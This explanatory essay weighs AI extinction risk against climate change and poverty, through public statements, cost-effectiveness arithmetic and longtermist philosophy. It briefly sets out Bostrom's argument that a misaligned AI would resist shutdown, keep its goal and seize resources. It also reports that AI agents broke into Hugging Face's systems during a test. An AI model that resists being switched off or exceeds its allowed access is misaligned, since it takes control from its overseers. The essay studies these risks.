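# Superintelligence, climate change and poverty: the dispute over which to put first

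## What the disagreement is about and how it began

Since about 2014, a number of AI researchers, philosophers and wealthy technology founders have publicly argued that very advanced AI could kill everyone, and that preventing this is among humanity's most urgent tasks. Their critics respond that climate change and poverty already harm very large numbers of people, and that worrying about AI that does not yet exist takes attention and money away from those problems. Some critics also distrust the concern because the most prominent people raising it are very rich.

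### The terms and the basic argument

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to popularize the term, used it in roughly this sense. Campaigners sometimes use a lower threshold. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, counts any AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which developers could achieve some time before they met Bostrom's definition.

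Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, whether the resulting failures are small or large. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for example through a worldwide tyranny that could never end. The term does not cover a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild.

Two intellectual movements, effective altruism and longtermism, come up constantly in the dispute. Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of its early members cared chiefly about global poverty. Toby Ord, for example, an Oxford philosopher who later wrote about extinction, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the far future deserve great or decisive weight today.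 Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, so a longtermist has reason to value even a small reduction in its probability very highly. But a person can fear AI without being a longtermist, because extinction in the next few decades would kill people alive now.

Bostrom argued that a misaligned superintelligence could kill people because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent and acquires more resources. A sufficiently capable system would therefore tend to seek these things whatever its final goal. In his example, an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture unproved at the time, might convert the whole Earth into computing equipment. It would have reason to act against people even if it didn't hate them, because they live on material it could use and might try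 to turn it off. If it were much better than humans at planning, they would probably lose. Bostrom thought engineers would struggle to avoid this outcome by choosing a better goal, since most goals, once written out for a machine, have consequences that the people who wrote them fail to foresee. Sceptics dispute several of these steps, including whether real systems will pursue any goal so single-mindedly and whether engineers would miss the chance to correct earlier, weaker versions.

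### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014. In August Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, agreed with the book that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, recommended it the following spring. The moral philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer also considered it important. Singer was by then famous for arguing that affluent people have a duty to relieve poverty abroad.

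Musk made his best-known remark that October at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, Musk thought AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and wanted an international framework to regulate it. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning in an interview, reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Hawking argued that a machine that matched human intelligence could redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, who evolve slowly, could not keep up. The BBC also interviewed Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time" and AI to help solve many of the world's problems, though he admitted that nobody could be sure.

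The open letter of January 2015 was a good deal milder than either warning. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, drafted it and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, records over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. Hawking and Musk signed too, and the total eventually passed 11,000. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), contains no mention of extinction. The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned poverty only as something AI might help to end. (A longer document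 attached to the letter did discuss the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems.)

This mildness was partly deliberate. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought one-sided coverage was damaging the field's reputation. Both groups signed, so a signature on the 2015 letter is poor evidence that a person feared extinction, although journalists and critics have sometimes read it that way. Musk signed and also gave the institute $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial, according to the *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015).

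### The one-sentence statement of 2023

Public interest in AI rose sharply after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories asked the world to treat "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They did not propose a law, budget or ban, or rank AI above other problems, but critics soon noticed that climate change was not among the risks listed.

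*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the time it appeared. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI. The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, as did Gates and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Some signatories fit badly with the idea of a purely technological elite, among them the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and, again, Singer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that the leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not signed.

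Sceptics immediately objected that several signatories were building the technology they said might cause extinction, and that companies gain when the public thinks their products are immensely powerful. The objection has some force against the executives, but much less against the professors of climate science or nuclear policy, who had no products to sell.

### From warnings to calls for limits

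In March 2023, two months before the one-sentence statement, the Future of Life Institute had already asked for a specific restriction, publishing an open letter that called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. The statements of 2025 and 2026 again demanded specific restrictions. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) describes the institute's launch of its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. More than 700 people signed at the start, including Hinton, Bengio, the Virgin founder Richard Branson, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports the project. By 2026 the number of signatures had passed 134,000. Hardin also reported a poll in which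 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The figure deserves some caution because the institute released the poll alongside its own campaign.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeated the same demand in March 2026, this time with backing from trade unions such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as religious and civic groups. Its text, which campaigners reproduce in *Say No To Reckless AI*, covers jobs, childhood, privacy and the concentration of power as well as superintelligence.

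In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In automated AI development, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Hawking had described a similar process twelve years earlier, but the signatories thought their employers might be close to it.

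They had some grounds for thinking so. As of late 2026, the leading models perform many software tasks at or above expert level, solve research problems in mathematics that specialists had failed to solve, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, judged the leading companies "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. No company has yet produced a superintelligence.

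Governments took up the subject in September, when the UN General Assembly met in New York. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) gives the Future of Life Institute's account of that week. Over the summer, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test, and a UN scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Leaders of about twenty countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The signatories, who included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, also wanted to ensure that stronger oversight did not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. President Trump rejected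 any international scheme to govern AI. Two days after the call, Amodei told the Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

The latest such statement came from Paris on 9 November 2026. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six governments, ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and several civil society groups committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They named misalignment and loss of control among the risks it should address. This commitment is much weaker than the prohibition the October 2025 signatories wanted. Popular campaigners are still pressing for more. In Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, online video creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them ask for a global slowdown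 through international agreements.

### Three disputes that people often run together

Arguments about all this tend to slide between questions that have separate answers.

One question is whether people who work on AI should concentrate on extinction or on harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, job loss and surveillance. Both camps regard AI as dangerous, and they compete for research posts and for the attention of the same regulators and journalists. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who belongs to the second camp, criticised the emphasis on runaway AI after the 2023 statement, especially when it came from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". The same campaign can also include both concerns. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged harms already under way when it published the 2023 statement, and the unions that backed the March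 2026 declaration have members whose jobs are at stake.

Whether AI deserves resources ahead of climate change and poverty is a different question, because the alternatives lie outside AI. Gebru and Bostrom could be allies here, both asking for money that might otherwise pay for malaria treatment or flood defences. The answer depends on how likely each harm is, how many people it affects, how much good additional effort would do, and whether the causes compete at all. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, published an open letter describing the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI as threats for leaders to tackle together.

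A third question is whether the wealth of some people who fear superintelligence is a reason to discount their fear. The researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker have both suggested that this fear comes most easily to people unaffected by present harms. Their claim concerns why certain people believe something, and settling it would leave the other two questions largely open. Someone could accept that some billionaires fear AI for selfish reasons and still think the danger is real, or could find that criticism unfair and still give everything to poverty relief because they consider its results more certain.

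Researchers and the rich are found on both sides of the dispute. Hinton and Bengio fear extinction, and so do Musk and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who helped to found the Future of Life Institute. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and signed the 2015 letter, has repeatedly dismissed the extinction scenario, as has the billionaire investor Marc Andreessen. Robock, a researcher, and Gates, one of the richest men in the world, have given most of their effort to climate change or poverty, and both signed the 2023 statement.

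## How the cost of choosing one problem over another is calculated

Signing a statement about AI took Gates and Robock almost no time or money, and it took nothing away from malaria research or climate science. But money and working years spent on one problem can't be spent on another. A foundation that gives $1 million to AI safety, meaning work to make advanced AI less likely to cause serious harm, can't give the same $1 million to a vaccination programme. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative people give up when they spend money, time or attention.

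The best alternative use of a donation may differ from what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. If a billionaire would otherwise have bought a yacht, a gift to AI safety took nothing from poor people. It still had an opportunity cost, because the money could have paid for vaccinations. A critic who correctly says the money would have done more good against poverty can therefore still be wrong to say that AI safety took it from the poor.

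### Why the next dollar matters more than the average dollar

A new donor can't change what earlier donors achieved, so the useful figure is marginal value, which is the good that the next unit of resources does, rather than the average unit. GiveWell (2021), an American organisation that looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, illustrates this with an invented example. In it, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on mosquito nets in the parts of Nigeria with the most malaria and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. It then spends $2 million in areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 a life, but a donor who arrives after the first million pays for the second group of nets, so $8,000 is the figure to compare with other uses of the money.

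A cause's excellent record can be a misleading guide to what a new donation would achieve. Mass immunisation of children has done enormous good per dollar, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pay for much of it, so the cheapest opportunities may be gone.

Other donors' reactions also complicate the calculation. Suppose somebody gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund in full anyway. GiveWell then gives the $50 it saved to the next programme on its list, which might be mosquito nets, so the donation in effect pays for nets.

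### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell publishes cost estimates for the four programmes it recommends most strongly. For grants made from 2022 to 2024, it estimates that saving a life cost an average of about $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 with mosquito nets. Most of the people saved are young children. A net costs only about $6 to deliver, but most children who receive one would have survived without it, so it takes roughly 900 nets to prevent one death.

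These are averages of past grants, rounded up to the nearest $500, and costs vary considerably between grants. Two March 2024 grants for the same malaria medicine had estimated costs of $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. GiveWell expects costs to rise as it funds the best opportunities and moves on to weaker ones.

Still, the evidence behind the figures is unusually good for charity. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates it "exceptionally strong" for three of the programmes and "very strong" for vitamin A, where results vary more between studies. Researchers have compared people who received these treatments with people who did not, often in many trials. GiveWell then has to estimate how far those results apply in a new place and what other funders would have done, so its final figure depends partly on judgement.

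### The three-factor method

Cost per life works well for comparing malaria medicine with mosquito nets, but it is much harder to use for problems where nobody has yet tested a solution. Effective altruists often use a method of cause prioritisation instead, comparing whole problems to decide where extra resources do most good. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the method in detail. It started at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly named Open Philanthropy. In an Effective Altruism Forum entry, Pablo (2022) credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with working out the version below in late 2014.

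The method has three factors:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three parts cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", which leaves the good done per extra dollar, the marginal value that a donor wants to know. In principle, estimating the parts separately gives the same result as estimating the whole directly, and each part may be easier to guess.

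Neglectedness has a large effect on the result. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field with $10 million, but a 0.001% increase for a field with $100 billion. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Going from $10 million to $20 million would then solve about as large a share as going from $10 billion to $20 billion, at a thousandth of the cost.

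An extra dollar can do more good on a smaller problem if that problem receives much less funding. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. If doubling either budget would prevent the same share of deaths, the next dollar prevents about 12.5 times as many deaths when spent on tuberculosis (100 divided by 8). Likewise, critics of AI safety who argue that poverty causes more suffering, and supporters who argue that extinction would be worse than poverty, also have to say what the next dollar would achieve.

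The "if" about doubling budgets matters because some problems are neglected for good reason. Ageing, for example, contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study its causes directly, but many scientists think it extremely hard to slow. Coefficient Giving has found tractability difficult to predict and now gives it somewhat less weight than before, and gives more to the size of the problem. This change would tend to favour AI safety, but it also makes the comparison depend less on evidence that the money works.

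The method is also easy to skew, deliberately or by accident. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, "malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because it is a particularly promising part of it. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a forum post about rough calculations of importance, tractability and neglectedness, describes how broadening a problem can also raise its score. Suppose a project would vaccinate 100 people, and its supporters redefine the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom hardly anybody can reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, and the field looks as neglected as before. A common rule of thumb holds that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100, so the supporters lower their tractability estimate by only that factor. The project now scores ten times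 higher, though the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

Estimates for AI safety can contain this mistake if they count the whole risk of extinction under importance but only the budgets of specialist charities under neglectedness. That leaves out much of what AI companies spend on making their systems follow instructions, some of which presumably reduces the same risk. Lizka trusts the method most for comparing narrow problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. Superintelligence is a much broader problem than malaria and a very different kind.

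Comparing such different problems also requires deciding how much of one kind of good is worth a given amount of another. In the 80,000 Hours scoring table, ending extreme poverty is worth the same as reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The organisation calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain, and they depend partly on the value it gives to future people. A reader who rejects them has no reason to accept the resulting ranking.

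### A break-even example

Counting only the lives of people now alive avoids the exchange rate. The illustrative calculation below shows how much $1 billion of AI safety work would have to reduce the chance of extinction to save as many lives, on average, as $1 billion of health programmes.

At $5,000 per life saved, a round number towards the upper end of GiveWell's range, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. Extinction would kill all of these people, so to save as many lives on average, $1 billion spent on reducing extinction risk would have to lower it by 200,000 divided by 8.2 billion. That is about 0.0024 percentage points, or one chance in 41,000. A risk of exactly 1% would have to fall to 0.9976%.

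Changing the assumptions about the health programmes moves this threshold only moderately:

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed to match $1 billion of health spending |
|---|---|
| $5,000 a life | 0.0024 percentage points |
| $3,500 a life, as for vitamin A | 0.0035 percentage points |
| $8,000 a life, if the best programmes are already full | 0.0015 percentage points |
| $5,000 a life, counting years of life: 60 for each child saved, 40 for the average person now alive | 0.0037 percentage points |

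The third row may be the most realistic for a sum this large. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $427 million directed to programmes that year, which GiveWell expects to save about 86,000 lives. GiveWell thought its grants might approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Another $1 billion would probably have to go to more expensive opportunities.

Beliefs about the risk from AI make far more difference. If the chance of extinction from AI is 10%, $1 billion has to remove only about 1/4,100 of that risk to match the health programmes. At 1% it has to remove about 1/410, at 0.1% about 1/41, and at 0.01% almost a quarter. Anyone who puts the chance below 0.0024% should prefer the health programmes even if $1 billion would eliminate the risk.

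The money might also do harm, for instance if researchers paid to study dangerous abilities helped companies build them sooner. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 30% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.004 points, which still makes the spending a better choice than the health programmes. If the odds were 60 to 40, the expected reduction would fall to 0.002 points and the health programmes would be the better choice.

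The main objection to the comparison is that only one side rests on measurement. Trials can show how many fewer children die when their villages receive malaria medicine, but nobody can run a trial in which some worlds fund AI safety and others don't. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), Michael Dickens wrote that the simple answer is no. He thought that rough estimates were possible, but that readers would disagree widely about the inputs and that different inputs would radically change the results.

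In the break-even example, if $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points, AI safety work saves a life for about $1,200, far less than any GiveWell programme. If it reduces the risk by 0.0001 points, saving a life costs about $122,000. Both guesses sound equally plausible to most people, and no experiment can show which is closer to the truth. GiveWell's estimates are also uncertain, but the disputed differences are hundreds or thousands of dollars.

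Supporters of AI safety can reply that a donor has to decide anyway, and that one who gives everything to malaria is acting as though the reduction were below the threshold, even without putting a number on it. This seems right, but it doesn't oblige anybody to trust the estimate. A person who has seen many confident plans fail may reasonably start by assuming that an untested one achieves very little.

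### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asked how much a society should be willing to pay for protection. He began with Covid-19, noting that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it infected or of the population at risk, depending on the measure. Many experts, he noted, think the danger from AI is at least as large.

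US government agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when deciding on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). Whether to spend close to that much depends on how far the spending would reduce the risk.

In the model, a typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. Extinction may happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with a probability *δ(x)* that falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

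*u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V*

where *u(c)* is the benefit from consumption now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* discounts it because it comes later. People should keep spending until the last dollar gives up as much enjoyment now as it gains in expected future life. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

Jones also had to assume how well spending works. The risk follows

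*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)*

Here *δ₀* is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and *α* measures how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones chose these values as plausible starting points, without data on what safety research achieves.

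With these inputs, the model's best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, the best amount falls to 8.3%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly affected it, and in about 65% it was at least 1% of GDP. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

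The baseline result looks too high, however. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000. It would cut the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. People in the model would be paying about four times what the protection is worth to them.

The reason seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model treats ten years as a single period but expresses the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life about ten times too valuable relative to the spending. Jones's test for whether any spending is worthwhile is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1: the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to remove that risk, in years of GDP (0.6). The baseline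 gives 3, but dividing by ten to correct the units gives 0.3, so the best amount to spend becomes zero. The simulations use the same set-up, so their averages are probably too high as well.

Jones's general argument can still hold despite that figure. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With an initial risk of 5%, the corrected test gives 1.5, so some spending is worthwhile. Spending can also be worthwhile at 1% if safety work is much cheaper than Jones assumed. But the baseline doesn't provide enough support for the claim that a 1% risk already justifies enormous spending for selfish reasons alone.

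Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. They want governments to rely on that analysis because the longtermist argument implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk. They think democratic governments can't make policy on that basis.

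These calculations don't settle whether AI should come before poverty. A rich country that values its citizens' lives at $10 million each will find many things worth buying that save far fewer lives per dollar than saving a life in Nigeria for $5,000. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, spending a year's US GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Even counting lives saved worldwide, that is about $1.5 million a life, or 300 times the cost in the break-even example. The first few billion dollars would probably do much better than this average. Even so, spending that is justified under American safety rules can still be poor value by GiveWell's standard.

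### Justice, rights and structural causes

Some critics object to the method itself, because a total of lives saved leaves out how people came to be in danger and what others owe them. Climate change is the clearest case, since rich countries produced a large share of past emissions and much of the damage falls on people who produced very little. Someone who floods a neighbour's house has to pay for the repairs, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. On this view, help with flood defences is partly compensation, so it has a claim on rich countries' money that AI safety lacks.

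One objection, based on rights, is that choosing by cost neglects people who are expensive to help. A child in Togo has as strong a claim to malaria medicine as a child in Borno, but by GiveWell's estimates the child in Togo costs nearly twice as much to save. A donor who always chose the lowest cost would leave that child until last, along with many people with disabilities and anybody who lives far from a road.

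Other critics focus on the structural causes of poverty. Mosquito nets save children but don't change the debts, trade rules or weak governments that keep a country poor. Political campaigns might change these, but researchers can't test a campaign for debt relief the way they test a medicine. A funder that demands trial evidence will therefore tend to treat the effects of poverty rather than its causes.

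Defenders of the method have a fairly good answer to the last of these objections, because the calculation doesn't require trials or exclude politics. Coefficient Giving supported campaigns to allow more housing in New York and California, and it cites lead poisoning as a cause where public authorities can make a large difference. After a 2019 study found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, local authorities acted and people's blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. GiveWell also makes some grants for policy change. However, these examples are little help against a harder version of the objection, which is that funders will favour changes that governments can make without upsetting powerful people.

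On rights, the reply is that everyone the money could help has a claim, including those who go without help when donors choose the more expensive option. By GiveWell's estimates, $65,000 would save ten lives in Togo or about eighteen in Borno, so choosing Togo for the sake of equality would mean about eight more deaths. Donors who care about equality can give extra weight to people who are worse off, but they then have to decide how much, usually without any say from the people affected.

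Justice is the most difficult consideration to fit into the three-factor method. A donor can treat what is owed as a separate debt, pay it first, and use the method only for the money that remains. This works for an individual with a small debt and a large fortune, but a rich country might have nothing left to allocate, since the cost of climate damage could exceed any aid budget it has ever approved. How much the comparison between AI and climate change matters therefore depends on how much rich countries owe, which the method cannot calculate.

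Some critics of AI safety also make the structural objection that the best work against poverty is political and can't be measured in advance. They can't consistently dismiss AI safety on the grounds that its effects can't be measured in advance either. They can still argue that political work has a better record. Campaigns have ended colonial rule and won labour rights, whereas historians can't verify that anyone has prevented human extinction.

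### Splitting the budget

A large funder that can't settle these questions may divide its money among the causes that different answers favour. Coefficient Giving calls this worldview diversification, where a worldview is a set of beliefs about facts, morals and methods that favours one kind of giving. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews that now guide its work: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an approach that includes animals.

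A serious argument against splitting money between causes is that a funder trying to help as much as possible on average should apparently put everything into its best guess. Investors diversify because losing everything would be a disaster, but a charity doesn't go bankrupt when one grant fails to do good. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted much of this reasoning in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) but still defended splitting.

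Karnofsky's first argument for splitting money among worldviews relied on diminishing returns. He guessed that, for causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, beyond a certain point ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, ten equal grants, one to each, do 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all the money to the best one does 2 × 5 = 10. On these assumptions, splitting the money does more good as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky recognised that this will not persuade longtermists who think that preventing extinction is thousands of times more valuable than anything else.

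Karnofsky also imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on the others' causes. The rich person's favourite cause would then lose about half of what it could have gained, and everybody else would gain a great deal. This gives the hedge a moral basis that doesn't depend on comparing the causes. It also addresses a common complaint about billionaires and AI, that a few people direct enormous sums according to their private fears.

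Coefficient Giving now justifies splitting its money among causes mainly by arguing that some values have no common scale. A person who cares most about present suffering and one who cares most about humanity's survival may disagree about what kind of thing matters, and more evidence wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Coefficient Giving calls this position controversial and accepts that splitting its money will fail to do the most good by any single standard. It also says that smaller donors may sensibly choose one area. A gift of $100 won't use up the best opportunities in any field, so the argument from diminishing returns hardly applies to it.

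A fixed split of the budget can waste money even by the standards of the people it is meant to satisfy. Suppose that disease monitoring in poor countries is 90% as good as the health fund's best grant, and also 90% as good as the catastrophe fund's best grant. Neither fund would pay for it alone. If each paid half, each would get 1.8 times as much for its money as from its best grant. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) argues that simple versions of the policy miss improvements like this. Letting the funds trade with each other might solve the problem, but Sempere thinks it would leave a deeper fault uncorrected. To find good trades, the funder would probably need to get better at comparing very different causes, and it divided the budget because those comparisons are difficult.

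## Possible extinction compared with certain harm

Poverty and extinction are probably the hardest pair to compare of all those a funder might avoid comparing by splitting its budget. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa, and it will certainly kill many people next year. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet and may never harm anybody. Longtermists still tend to put preventing extinction first because of how many people could live in the future, while others do so because they think AI could well kill everyone now alive.

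### The longtermist argument

The best-known academic version comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2019), in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argued that in a wide class of decisions the best option is the one with the best effects on the very distant future. Applied to extinction, the argument has four premises:

1. A life matters equally whenever the person lives.
2. Vastly many people may live in the future.
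3. Extinction would prevent all of them from living.
4. People today can lower the probability of extinction.

If all four are true, a small reduction in the risk of extinction can be worth more than anything a donor could do for people alive today. Thornley explains in the *Summary* of the paper that this is a claim about value, and that Greaves and MacAskill defend a separate claim about duty. Someone could agree that preventing extinction does the most good and still deny that anybody is obliged to work on it. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) argued that people are obliged to, because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small.

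### Whether possible people count

Few people dispute that date of birth is morally irrelevant. Burying poison where it will kill a child in 200 years seems about as bad as burying it where it will kill a child tomorrow. The serious objection concerns people who may never exist. Philosophers such as Jan Narveson have held that adding happy people to the world doesn't make it better. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but doesn't wrong the people whose births it prevents, because they will never exist.

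A critic who counts only harm to particular people also loses much of the case for protecting distant generations from warming. Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two almost everybody alive under one policy would never have existed under another. Someone born into a hotter world in 2200 can't complain that stricter limits on emissions would have improved their life, because with those limits somebody else would have been born instead.

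A person can support climate policy and still reject the longtermist argument by caring how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but not how many of them there are. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who will only suffer, so defenders of this view have to explain why the prospect of a happy life isn't an equally strong reason to create a child. Philosophers haven't agreed on an explanation. A person can reasonably reject the premise that the number of future people matters, but is then left with this problem.

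The claim that extinction removes everything of value is also open to doubt, though the reasons for doubting it offer little comfort to people alive now. The AI systems that replaced humans might have good lives, or humanity's descendants might otherwise have suffered so much that their absence is no loss.

### How long humanity can expect to last

Greaves and MacAskill ask how many people would follow us if humanity lasted as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which would leave 7,000 centuries. At ten billion births a century, 70 trillion more people would be born. Estimates that include settling space and running conscious minds on computers are far larger, and Bostrom has suggested 10^58.

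The philosopher David Thorstad has written a series of papers against such calculations, which he thinks contain recurring errors. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he objected that some longtermists measure a reduction in risk over the whole of humanity's future. Cutting that total risk by one percentage point would mean making thousands of later centuries safer, which no donor today can do. Others ignore background risk, so they count everyone saved from AI as also safe from engineered diseases. Many also assume that the population will grow to whatever number the Earth or the galaxy could support, although birth rates have fallen in most countries and the population may shrink.

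Thorstad's most surprising argument is that a high risk of extinction makes it less valuable to reduce the risk now. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In its simplest form, each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

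*v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is only four centuries long. Now suppose that people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk, *r*, and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. If one century is worth *v*, surviving this one is worth *v/r*, counting this century and the expected ones after it. The gain is therefore *f* × *v*. Even removing all of this century's risk gains no more than the value of one century, because the people it saves face the same danger in every later century.

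In this model, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a whole century if the risk is 1% per century, but a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%. A higher risk therefore makes each percentage point of reduction worth less, though pessimists about extinction often assume that their pessimism strengthens the case for preventing it.

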